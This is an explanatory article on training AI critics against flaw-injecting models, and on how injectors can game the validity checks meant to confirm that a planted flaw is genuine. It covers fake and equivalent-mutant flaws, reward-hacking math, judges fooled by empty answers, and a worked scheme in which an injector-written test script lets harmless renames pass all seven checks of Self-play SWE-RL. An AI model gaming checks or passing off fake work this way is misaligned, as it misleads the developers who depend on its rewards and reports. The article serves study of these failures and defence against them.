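# How error injectors game the check that a planted flaw is genuine

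## The training game and the role of the validity check

An AI critic is a model that reads a piece of work, such as a program, a proof or a worked answer to a math problem, and reports whether it contains a flaw and where. Developers use critics to help review work that people have too little time or expertise to review alone. One way to train a critic is to set it against a second model, the *injector*, which edits correct work to plant a flaw. The critic receives reward for finding the flaw, and the injector receives reward when the critic misses it. Papers also call the injector a sneaky generator, a challenger or a bug-injection agent. Before either model receives reward, a procedure called the *validity check* decides whether the edit counts as a real flaw. An injector can therefore raise its reward either by planting flaws that are harder to find or by exploiting the check's mistakes.

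### Why the flaws are planted

Critics are useful because mistakes in reasoning are hard to spot, but this also makes critics hard to grade. If a critic reports an error in the fourteenth step of a long derivation, someone who can follow that step, usually an expert, has to confirm it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) name two further obstacles in *SPC* (short for self-play critic). Models change so fast that labels written for one model's mistakes may not fit the next model's, and individual reasoning steps, unlike final answers, have no answer key.

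Planting the flaw avoids most of these problems. The injector starts from correct work and changes a known place, so a program can grade the critic by comparing its answer with the record of the edit. People can also plant flaws, as contractors did for OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). Evaluators of AI peer review plant errors too, because nobody has a full list of the errors in a real scientific paper. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) injected known errors into clean papers and measured how many each system found.

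In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, a formula scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Self-play* is reinforcement learning against a copy of the model or a partner that trains alongside it, so the opposition gets harder as the model improves. One model may fill both roles, as in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), where it plants and repairs bugs in real software repositories. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without doing the task. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), for example, a model trained on the approval of a judge model that had no answer key. The share of its grade-school math answers that the judge passed rose from about 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

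### Origin in prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI developed the game in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school math problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. The researchers instructed the prover to play either a helpful or a "sneaky" role. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong ones in the sneaky role. After each round the researchers retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the newest sneaky solutions, so a trick that had worked once tended to fail the next time.

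OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), includes some of the results. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct and the error was in how it read the problem. It multiplied Aliya's age by five, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75.

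Every problem came with a known answer, and a grading program compared the prover's answer with it, so there was no dispute that 36 was wrong. This is about as firm as a validity check gets, but it only works where such answers exist. Kirchner and colleagues list certified answers as a prerequisite and expect the method to matter less in fields where they are hard or expensive to collect. A wrong final answer also doesn't show which step went wrong, which a critic has to learn to identify.

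The 2024 work aimed mainly to make correct solutions easier to check. Its provers lost some accuracy in exchange, a loss that *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tries to remove. The 2024 work also suggested that a sneaky prover might be useful for producing flawed work on which to train critics. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) built a game to train critics and kept the final answer as the check. The critic earns its main reward when its report agrees with the answer key about whether the solution is right.

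### One round of play

Suppose the task reads "return the average of a list of numbers", and the correct work is this short Python function:

```python
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for x in numbers:
        total += x
    return total / len(numbers)
```

The injector receives the function and edits it. For example, it might change the last line to divide by `len(numbers) - 1`. The function then returns 6 instead of 4 for the list 2, 4, 6.

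The validity check comes next, and for code it usually involves unit tests, small programs that call the function and compare the result with the expected one. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) counts an edited program as a bug if it runs and fails at least one such test, and the injector is penalized for anything else. This edited function would pass a test on the list 2, 4, 6. The critic then reads the function, without being told that anything has changed, and judges it either correct or flawed in a particular place. The reward formula scores both models, and the training algorithm updates them. It moves the injector towards edits that passed the validity check and that the critic missed, and the critic towards verdicts that matched the check's result. The next round starts with the updated models.

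Chen and colleagues run the same round on mathematics. Ordinary language models, the *solvers*, first write step-by-step solutions. The researchers pick a random step from a correct solution, and the injector chooses one of five types of error and rewrites the step to include it. A step of algebra has no unit tests, so a solver finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the edited one. The share of attempts that reach the right answer is the *solve rate*. The edit counts as a flaw if the solve rate is at least 75% from the original step and zero from the edited one. The critic reads the problem, the steps so far and the edited step, then writes a short critique that ends in a verdict. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

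After two rounds of this, the critic's average score on ProcessBench, a benchmark of reasoning steps with human labels, had risen from 70.8% to 77.7%. Both models had first learned their roles from a collection of steps that people had marked as right or wrong. The second round's result depended on which versions of the models played each other. After the first round, the new injector fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those lopsided games lowered the critic's score from 76.8% to 72.0%. The critic reached 77.7% with training on games between the new injector and the old critic, which the injector fooled 32.5% of the time.

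A critic that saw only planted flaws could answer "flawed" every time and never lose, so designers mix in *clean controls*, which are pieces of unedited, correct work. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) makes half of the critic's inputs clean. A critic that always answers "flawed" then averages zero, because it gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Half of the training programs in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) are also correct. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) pairs three error-injected copies of each scientific paper with one clean copy, which is used to count false alarms.

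### Genuine, fake, ambiguous and untraceable flaws

The change to the divisor is a *genuine flaw* because it makes the work wrong by the standard the task sets. The standard has to come from the task because running a program only shows what the program does. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) measured how far a program's output can depart from what the task requires. They fine-tuned a small model to misread "at most n" as "fewer than n", let it write task descriptions and matching programs, and used the programs' output as the answer key. In one round, all 431 answers they could check contained the misreading. After three rounds of training on such keys, the model gave the true answer at most 3% of the time on test items where the misreading changed the answer.

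A *fake flaw* leaves the work correct, although the injector offers it as a flaw. In the averaging function, renaming `total` to `s` on every line is a fake flaw, since the function returns exactly what it returned before. (Renaming it on the first line alone would be a genuine one, because Python would stop with an error as soon as it reached the old name.)

Now suppose the injector adds a line that returns 0 when the list is empty. The original function stops with a division-by-zero error on an empty list, and the task does not mention empty lists. One competent reviewer could call 0 a sensible default, and another could call it a bug that hides missing data. This is an *ambiguous flaw*, one that competent judges, given the task, could reasonably call right or wrong. Tests that included an empty list would show a difference between the two versions, and tests that left it out would not,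 so the label would depend on who wrote the tests. Short, plain specifications reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Chauhan and colleagues used one-sentence specifications but still fixed the correct reading by convention, and they did not test whether human readers would all agree with it.

An *untraceable flaw* does break the work, but no critic or solver could locate or explain it from what it is shown. Suppose the injector replaces the loop with a call to a helper function in another file that the critic does not see, and the helper skips one of the numbers at random in about one call out of a hundred. The function is now wrong, and a check that happens to catch a bad run is right to accept the edit. But the critic sees only a call that looks harmless. If the random skip were written out in the function itself, a careful reader could point to it.

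### How the check sets the rewards

Every edit ends in one of three ways. The check rejects it, or the check accepts it and the critic catches it, or the check accepts it and the critic misses it. The two papers on mathematical reasoning attach these rewards:

| Outcome | Injector, Juneja and colleagues | Injector, Chen and colleagues | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check rejects the edit | −1 | −1 | Juneja and colleagues: the label is "correct"; Chen and colleagues: the critic never sees the edit |
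| Check accepts, critic catches | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Check accepts, critic misses | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Juneja and colleagues thus score a real flaw that the critic catches higher than an edit that breaks nothing, whereas Chen and colleagues penalize their injector equally for both.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the check rejected most of the injector's edits. The starting injector got 21.5% of its edits past the check, and 20.6% of those fooled the starting critic. Out of a thousand edits, the check would reject 785, the critic would catch 171, and about 44 would get past both. With the final injector and the same critic, those numbers would be roughly 664, 234 and 102. The penalty for rejected edits contributes to this improvement. When the researchers left those edits out of the injector's training data, only 12.1% of its edits passed the check.

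The critic's reward depends on whether its verdict matches the label, and for an edited piece of work the label comes from the check. If the check rejects the renamed-variable edit from the earlier example, as it should, "correct" remains the right verdict on the function. If the check accepts the edit, which is a *false accept*, the label becomes "flawed". The critic then loses a point for correctly finding nothing wrong and gains one for inventing a fault.

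The opposite mistake, a *false reject*, occurs when the check rejects a genuine flaw. Under the formula of Juneja and colleagues, the broken step would then be labeled "correct", and a critic that pointed out the error would lose a point. Chen and colleagues drop rejected edits before the critic sees them, so in their setup the penalty falls on the injector, even though it planted a genuine flaw.

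In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train an injector to write answers that a source document does not support, and a critic to spot them. The injector's reward grows with the share of the critic's attempts that fail. When the researchers removed the check that each flaw was genuine, the injector began writing answers that the document did support. The critic had no error to find, and the injector's average reward reached 1.0. The researchers inspected ten of these answers by hand and found no genuine flaws, compared with nine out of ten when the check was in place. Ten answers is a very small sample, but a fall from nine to none is too large to attribute to chance.

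## Why the injector is rewarded for flaws that are not real

When Yang and colleagues removed their check, the injector stopped planting real flaws. A check that is right nine times out of ten can still leave the injector an incentive to plant fakes, because a competent critic will find no flaw in any fake that the check accepts. Whether the injector gains by faking depends on how often the check accepts a fake and how much reward a genuine flaw would have brought.

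### When faking pays

The injector receives +1 when the critic misses an accepted edit, 0 when the critic catches it, and a penalty of *c* when the check rejects the edit. Let *a* be the chance that the check accepts a fake flaw, *f* the chance that the critic misses an accepted fake, and *g* the chance that the critic misses a genuine flaw. Assume for now that the check accepts every genuine flaw.

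A genuine flaw then earns *g* on average. A fake earns +1 with probability *af* and costs *c* with probability 1 − *a*. Faking therefore pays when

*af* − *c*(1 − *a*) > *g*

Suppose a check accepts one fake in ten (*a* = 0.1), and a critic passes 90% of accepted fakes (*f* = 0.9) but misses 2% of genuine flaws (*g* = 0.02). Without a penalty, the injector earns an average reward of 0.09 for a fake and 0.02 for a genuine flaw. With a penalty of 1 when the check rejects a flaw, the average reward for a fake falls to −0.81, so the injector does better by planting genuine flaws.

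Rearranging the inequality shows that the injector does better by faking when *a* is above (*g* + *c*)/(*f* + *c*). In this example, that threshold is about 0.02 without a penalty and about 0.54 with a penalty of 1. Even a penalty of 0.08 would deter faking at *a* = 0.1.

The penalty only works if the injector gets a lower reward for a rejected edit than for a caught one. The rewards used by Juneja and colleagues meet this condition and match the case *c* = 1. Chen and colleagues give −1 for both, so their injector's average reward depends only on how often it wins, and the injector does better by faking whenever *af* exceeds *g*, just as it would with no penalty.

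False rejects also weaken the penalty, because they lower the average reward for honest attempts. Suppose the check in the example rejects half of all genuine flaws and *c* is 1. The injector then loses 0.49 on average when it plants a genuine flaw, and faking becomes the better choice once *a* exceeds about 0.27.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Most checks make mistakes in a pattern rather than at random, so *a* differs from one fake to another and an average doesn't describe it well. For example, adding the numbers in reverse order in the averaging function from the previous section is harmless, but it can change the last decimal place of the result. The edited function would then fail a test that requires exact equality, and the check would accept the harmless edit as a real flaw.

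Suppose a check accepts 1% of fakes of each of nine kinds and 91% of fakes of a tenth kind. It then accepts 10% of an even mixture of all ten. But if an injector makes only the tenth kind, *a* is 0.91, and with the other numbers as before, each fake earns about 0.73 on average, even with a penalty of 1.

Model judges have weaknesses of about this size. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges on answers with no content. GPT-4o accepted punctuation-only answers up to 35% of the time, and two large open models accepted just the words "Thought process:" 60–90% of the time. Judges trained to resist such answers accepted almost none of them.

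A check that makes fewer errors can still produce a worse model. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a check that also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. The models improved for a while and then stalled. They then halved the range of wrong answers the check accepted, so that an answer could be too high but not too low, or the reverse. The new check made strictly fewer errors at the start, yet the models trained on it ended up worse, probably because it pushed them consistently in one direction.

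Which weak spot a model exploits also depends on what the model tends to produce. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on math problems with a model judge as the only source of reward. For each of 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone opening brace, they measured beforehand how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The model came to exploit one of these in 12 of the 36 main runs. In those runs, the first kind it exploited was always the one with the highest product of the two rates, but it was the kind the judge accepted most often in only six of them. The judge's overall accuracy predicted exploitation worse than guessing.

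Lyu and colleagues first had to teach their model to give the empty answers, because it almost never gave them unprompted (19 times in 174,760 responses). An injector produces fake flaws without being taught to, because it produces one whenever it tries to break the work and fails.

### How a better critic makes the problem worse

Suppose an injector makes 1,000 edits, of which 100 are fake. The check accepts all the genuine flaws and 10% of the fakes, and the critic passes 90% of the accepted fakes. The table compares a critic that misses 20% of genuine flaws with one that misses 2%.

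| | Edits | Accepted | Injector's wins, *g* = 0.2 | Injector's wins, *g* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 100 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Genuine | 900 | 900 | 180 | 18 |
| Fake share | 10% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 33% |

Training reinforces the injector's wins, and against the better critic a third of those wins are fakes. Someone who inspected a random sample of accepted edits might still conclude that the check was working, because only about one in ninety would be fake.

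A crude model of training without a penalty assumes that the injector makes fake and genuine edits in the next round in the same proportions as in this round's wins. Against the weaker critic, the share of fakes falls from 10% to 4.8% and then to about 2%. Against the stronger critic, it rises from 10% to 33%, then 69%, then 91%. Real training algorithms take smaller steps, and both *f* and *g* change as the critic learns from its labels, but the share of fakes moves in the same direction. A perfect critic would catch every genuine flaw and correctly pass every fake, so the injector could win only with fakes.

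Chen and colleagues' critic improved enough for this to matter. If *f* were 0.9, the drop in the injector's win rate from 32.5% against the old critic to 13.2% against the new one would have lowered the value of *a* above which faking is worthwhile from 0.36 to 0.15. The researchers did not measure how many of the accepted flaws were fake, so nobody knows whether *a* for their check was above that threshold.

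Lyu and colleagues saw a similar effect when honest reward was scarce. Their model exploited the judge only when training on hard problems, which it seldom solved. Their algorithm compares each attempt with others at the same problem, so an empty answer that the judge accepted stood out more when the other attempts had failed. The algorithm reinforced that answer about 2.6 times as strongly as it would have on an easy problem.

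### Why the injector need not intend to cheat

The injector can learn to make fake edits without recognizing that they are fake. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checks in reinforcement learning. They note that GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, amplifies whatever the check accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. If an injector tries to introduce an error, fails, and is rewarded anyway, the next update makes similar failures more likely.

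The same process selects for any other trait that the reward ignores. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, the injector was rewarded for bugs that were valid and suitably difficult, whether or not they resembled the bugs that programmers write. The repair model's performance on human-written bugs improved early in training and later declined, even as it kept learning to fix the injector's bugs. This pattern is consistent with the injector drifting towards odd edits that happened to fail the tests. Those edits were still real bugs, so the study shows drift rather than faked bugs.

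However, false accepts do not always become more common during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small models to write code, using a public set of tasks with about three tests each. The tests accepted some wrong programs from the first steps of training, but the share of these programs did not grow over 400 steps. The main model finished within 0.2 percentage points of a copy trained on about a hundred tests per task. The models wrote the same wrong programs before training, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the models to seek them out. But Zhang's models earned the same reward for a wrong program that passed as for a correct one, whereas an injector facing a strong critic can earn more from a fake flaw than from a genuine one.

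### Proofs about rewarding false accepts

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies the effect of false accepts mathematically. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check gives a model a reward of 1 for each answer the check accepts and 0 for each it rejects. The check in the paper's analysis accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which the paper calls hacks.

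Let *p* be the share of answers that the check accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The average reward is *p*, while the share of answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*). If training raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 and *q* from 0.3 to 0.5, the reward goes up and the share of correct answers falls from 35% to 30%. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls during some stretch of training exactly when, at some moment,

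*p* × (growth rate of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (growth rate of *p*)

They also derive when *q* grows. Let **u**, **h** and **r** be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, that is, the directions in which changing the model's parameters makes each group more likely fastest. The share of hacks grows when

(**h** − **u**) · (**u** − **r**) + *q*|**h** − **u**|² > 0

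The second term is never negative, and with the gradients held fixed it increases with *q*, so hacks can help produce more hacks. The first term is positive when the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative, sometimes enough to make *q* shrink. In simulations of a simple decision problem, the result depended on the initial share of hacks among accepted answers. Correctness improved when that share was 10%, improved and then declined when it was 30%, and declined throughout when it was 50%.

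The researchers then trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check looked only at the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint that had those two right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had supplied this shortcut and fine-tuned the model on examples of it beforehand. The experiment therefore shows how far the process can go once hacks are common, but gives little evidence of how often they arise unaided.

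Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record alone. Two training runs could use the same check and make the same random choices, but with every accepted answer correct in one and some wrong in the other. The check gives the same verdicts in both, so the rewards, updates and logs are identical, and any alarm based on the logs must go off in both or in neither. For the same reason, no correction based only on the logs can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers.

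Independent labels can overcome this limit. The researchers revealed whether some accepted answers were actually correct and used those labels to steer training away from hacks. The language model then answered 97.2% of test problems correctly when they labeled every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they labeled a random quarter.

The argument about the record also applies to the injector game. If the injector's win rate rises, its flaws may be getting subtler or more of them may be fake, and nobody could tell which from the logged verdicts and rewards alone. A person who understands the task could still tell by reading the edits, because the proofs cover only methods that use nothing but the record to judge what is correct.

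The growth conditions apply less directly to injectors because they assume a check that never changes and never rejects correct work, rewards of only 0 or 1, and updates without sampling noise. An injector's reward depends on a critic that keeps changing, and the reward may include a penalty for rejected edits.

Random mistakes by the check do more harm in the injector game than in ordinary training. In ordinary training, correct answers still earn more on average than wrong ones, provided the check accepts them more often. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that reached 72% on a math benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of its training questions, compared with about 76% without flips. In the injector game, however, a genuine flaw earns the injector only *g*, which falls as the critic improves. With *g* at 0.02, *f* at 0.9 and no penalty, fakes earn more than genuine flaws once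 the check accepts just over 2% of the fakes, even if its mistakes are random.

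## Using failing tests to prove that a bug is real

A check that runs the code can reject almost every edit that doesn't change what the program does, without anyone having to read or judge the code. Suppose a test passes on the original program and fails on the edited one. If the test is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same result on the same code, the edit must have changed the program's behavior. For the averaging function, a test on the list 2, 4, 6 fails when the divisor is changed but still passes when the variable is renamed.

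A passing test does not prove that the code is correct. An edit that makes a function wrong only for lists of more than a thousand numbers would pass a test on a shorter list, and a check that relied on that test would reject a genuine flaw. A failing test also shows only that the function's behavior changed. Whether the new behavior is wrong depends on whether the test's expected result is correct.

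### Edits that change the text but not the behavior

Software engineers met this problem long before anyone trained AI critics. In *mutation testing*, they plant small faults in a program to measure how many its tests catch. Each altered copy is called a mutant, and a test "kills" a mutant by failing on it. No test can kill an *equivalent mutant*, because it behaves exactly like the original program. For example, if a loop's counter starts at 0 and goes up by one each time, changing the loop's condition from `i < 10` to `i != 10` has no effect, because the loop still stops at 10. An injector that submitted this edit would be submitting a fake flaw.

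*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent, meaning that they always behave like the original program. *Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2012) explains that deciding whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable, so no procedure can correctly determine in every case whether a mutant is equivalent.

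No procedure can always tell whether a mutant is equivalent to the original code. For example, a function might return 0, while its mutant first runs some other program, ignores the output and then returns 0. The mutant is equivalent if the other program eventually finishes, but not if it runs forever. A procedure that could always identify equivalent mutants could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

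A tester can't be sure why a mutant survives. According to *Cerebro* (2021), it may be equivalent to the original program, or it may be "stubborn", meaning that a test nobody has written yet would kill it. A validity check can avoid the question by rejecting every edit that comes without a failing test. It then accepts no equivalent mutants, but it also rejects genuine flaws that the tests miss.

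Data from Meta give some idea of both effects. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, asked a language model to write privacy bugs into thousands of pieces of the company's code. They kept the 9,095 results that compiled and passed all the existing tests, because they wanted faults those tests missed. A quarter of these were identical to the original code. The researchers examined 381 mutants by hand and found that 137 (36%) were equivalent to the original code. In 93 of the 381, the model had only added a comment, such as one announcing a bug in how the code treated inactive users.

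These shares are probably higher than they would be among all the model's edits, because the researchers had already set aside the edits that made a test fail. A check that required a failing test would have rejected all 381 mutants. Rejecting the 137 that didn't change the code's behavior would have been correct, but rejecting the 244 that did would have been a mistake.

### The five files and seven checks of Self-play SWE-RL

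Self-play SWE-RL, the system that Wei and colleagues built, relies on failing tests to establish that a bug is real. It has a solver in place of a critic. The injector receives a packaged copy of the repository with the software needed to run it, but no bug reports and no instructions for running the tests. It has to explore the code, work out how to test it, and submit five files:

- `bug_inject.diff` contains the edits that break the code.
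- `test_script.sh` contains the commands that run the tests.
- `test_parser.py` is a program that reads the printed test output and marks each test as passed or failed.
- `test_files.txt` lists the test files that the system restores to their original versions before it grades a repair.
- `test_weaken.diff` contains edits that delete or loosen tests so that they no longer catch the bug.

The last file imitates ordinary software projects, where bugs survive because no test catches them. The solver starts with the broken code and the weakened tests. Its only description of the bug is the weakening patch in reverse, which shows the tests the repaired code must pass. The system also deletes the repository's history so the solver cannot look up the original code.

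Before the solver sees anything, the system runs seven checks on the submission.

| Check | What it requires | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Test files | Every listed test file exists in the original repository, and the list includes every file that the weakening patch changes | Test files that the injector invents, and weakened tests that the system would fail to restore |
| Parser | The parser reliably turns test output into a list of passed and failed tests | Results that the later checks could not read |
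| Test script | On the original code, the script reports more than a set number of passing tests | Scripts that run few tests or none |
| Bug scope | The bug patch changes at least a set number of files | Small edits confined to one place |
| Bug validity | At least a set number of tests that pass on the original code fail on the edited code | Equivalent mutants, other edits that the tests cannot detect, and failures that were there before the edit |
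| Test weakening | Some of the failing tests pass after the weakening patch | Patches that hide nothing and so tell the solver nothing about the bug |
| Inverse mutation testing | Restoring any one of the changed files makes at least one failing test pass | Harmless edits that pad the patch to reach the minimum number of files |

Inverse mutation testing removes parts of a fault from broken code to find out which parts matter, whereas ordinary mutation testing adds faults to correct code to measure the tests. Suppose the injector has to change at least three files. It breaks date handling in one file and currency rounding in another, and it renames a variable in a third. Five tests fail. The system restores the date file alone and reruns the tests, and two of the five pass. It then returns to the fully broken code and restores the rounding file alone, and the other three pass. When it restores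 only the file with the renamed variable, all five still fail, so the check rejects the submission.

The check restores one file at a time, so it can't separate a harmless edit from a real bug in the same file. If the injector had renamed the variable in the date file, the rename would have passed along with the real bug. The check can also reject genuine flaws. If two files each contain a bug that alone makes the same tests fail, those tests still fail when only one file is restored, so the check treats both files as irrelevant.

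### Results, and how much the check contributed

Wei and colleagues used a version of Meta's Code World Model, with 32 billion parameters, that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The model learned from both planting and repairing bugs. A submission that failed any check earned the injector −1. Otherwise the solver usually made eight attempts at the repair, and the injector's reward depended on the solve rate *s*:

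- −0.8 if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed
- 1 − 1.8*s* in all other cases

A bug that one attempt in eight repaired thus earned 0.775, and one that seven in eight repaired earned −0.575.

Training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that human engineers screened for quality, and by 7.8 points on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 harder ones. Throughout training, the model also scored higher than a copy trained in the same software environments with human-written problem descriptions and ready-made tests. The benchmark problems come as written descriptions, which the self-play model never saw in training, so some of what it learned carried over to a different kind of task.

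Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) later tried to reproduce the method in *SWE-growth* and found a much smaller gain. Their model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, an increase about as large as the standard deviation between their evaluation runs (1.3 points). This suggests that the size of the gain depends heavily on the setup. It doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues' result, because the model and training setup differed from theirs.

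Wei and colleagues also tested how much it helped to include the solve rate in the injector's reward. They trained a version in which the injector earned +1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that failed, regardless of how the solver did. It performed almost as well as the full system. The researchers suspect that an injector can't learn what makes a bug suitably hard from the solve rate, because a rate based on a few attempts is too noisy and a single number contains too little information.

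The quality of the checks matters a great deal because, in the simplified version, the injector's reward depended only on whether they accepted its bug. A fake that passed would have earned as much as the best genuine bug. But the injector had little reason to look for fakes, because its prompts told it to delete substantial pieces of code or undo past fixes, and either easily makes tests fail. In the game with a strong critic, the injector has more reason to fake flaws, because genuine ones seldom earn anything.

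### When the injector writes the test script

In this system, the injector writes both the test script and the parser, which together determine whether a test counts as passed. The first check requires that the test files already exist, but the script can do more than run them.

Suppose a script stores a fingerprint of each source file, a short code computed from its text, and reports a failed test whenever a file no longer matches. On the original code, every test passes. If the injector renames a variable in each of three files, three tests fail, and restoring any one file makes its test pass again. The script could also ignore one of the mismatches whenever a test file has changed, which would satisfy the check on test weakening. The renames would then pass all seven checks without introducing a bug.

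Wei and colleagues do not report that their injector did anything like this. In the full system, a solver could satisfy the script only by restoring the original text exactly, so nearly every attempt would fail and the injector would receive −0.8. In the version that ignored the solver, the injector would have received +1 for the same trick. The paper's appendix considers what an injector could gain from controlling the tests, for instance by making them fail at random.

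In Liang and colleagues' system, the injector works on past bugs that developers have already fixed, and the tests come from the project rather than from the injector. The system first confirms that the chosen tests pass on the repaired code. It then confirms that the injector's patch applies and stays within limits on what it may edit, that the chosen tests now fail, and that certain other tests still pass. The last condition blocks edits that simply break the whole program.

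An edit that is otherwise acceptable but makes no chosen test fail earns zero rather than a penalty. A harmless edit has almost no chance of passing this check, so the injector gains nothing by submitting one. Omitting the penalty would be risky if the check often accepted fakes. The drawback is that the method needs past bugs with working tests (the researchers started from 101), whereas Wei and colleagues need only a repository that runs.

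### What a failing test leaves unproven

Even a test written in good faith can check for more than the task requires. Most tests in SWE-bench Verified come from the change that originally fixed the problem and were written to confirm that one fix. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task is to stop a date-selection field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return the exact text "0-0-0", which the bug report never mentions. A repair that returns the values the person entered would stop the crash but still fail the test.

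An injector could exploit such a test by starting from the code that returns "0-0-0" and changing it to return the entered values. The test would fail, and the check would accept the edit as a bug. A critic that read the bug report and found nothing wrong would lose a point, although its verdict was reasonable. The solver in Self-play SWE-RL has some protection because it sees the tests it must satisfy, but a critic that judges code against a written description lacks that protection.

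To estimate how common these tests are, Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to check, from each task's description and tests, whether some reasonable, correct repair would fail. They flagged a task only if both models' answers were yes. The method caught 89% of tasks known to have this problem and wrongly flagged 4% of tasks known to be sound. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

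The researchers then had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and regraded 2,186 repairs that had failed them, of which 61% now passed. Some of those repairs were probably wrong, because looser tests also accept more bad repairs. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the repairs that had previously failed now passed. The gap between the two figures is still strong evidence that many of the original tests were too strict.

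Human reviewers have found similar problems. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models could not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The engineers examined only tasks that the model had trouble solving, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

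A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. This means Wei and colleagues measured their gains on benchmarks with many faulty tests, although the model was graded by the same tests before and after training.

The argument from a failing test also assumes that the test is stable. Suppose a test fails at random in one run out of ten. The chance that it passes before a harmless edit and fails after it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If a script runs 20 such tests that fail independently, the chance that at least one falsely indicates a bug is about 85%. Running each version three times, and requiring three passes followed by three failures, cuts the chance for a single test to less than 0.1%.

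*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses a weaker version of this safeguard. Its filter runs the correct solution three times, with different random seeds and the tests in a different order, and drops the task if the results differ. The filter removed 166 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair problems. Most had tests that relied on the order in which Python lists a set's items, on randomized internal codes or on the computer's time zone. But a test that fails at random one time in ten would pass all three runs about 73% of the time, so the filter mainly removes very unstable tests.

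Wei and colleagues tell their injector to leave out tests that fail on the original code, noting that these may be unstable. However, none of their seven checks repeats a test to see whether its result holds. Requiring several tests to fail helps, unless something other than the bug, such as a slow network connection, makes them all fail. AI-written tests may need particular care. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) identifies careless handling of files and calls to unpredictable functions as a major cause of instability in tests that AI agents add to open-source projects.

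Finally, a failing test does not show that a bug is worth learning from. When Wei and colleagues simply told their injector to plant bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Those bugs were real, but training on them gave the worst results of the three injection methods they tried. The best method combined deleting code with undoing past changes. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* found that its injector drifted away from realistic bugs, and rewarded edits that resembled a reference collection of bugs from people and language models. It also trained the repair model on that collection. Together these changes raised the average repair rate by 7 percentage points over ordinary self-play.

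### How often tests are defective

Tests can also be too weak. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write incorrect repairs that would still pass the tests. The model succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, nine in the first round of attempts and five more after it saw why its earlier attempts had failed. On R2E-Gym, another collection of repair tasks, it made one attempt per task and succeeded on 4 of 16. The samples are small, and the 49 tasks came from only two of the benchmark's twelve repositories, so the rates could be different elsewhere.

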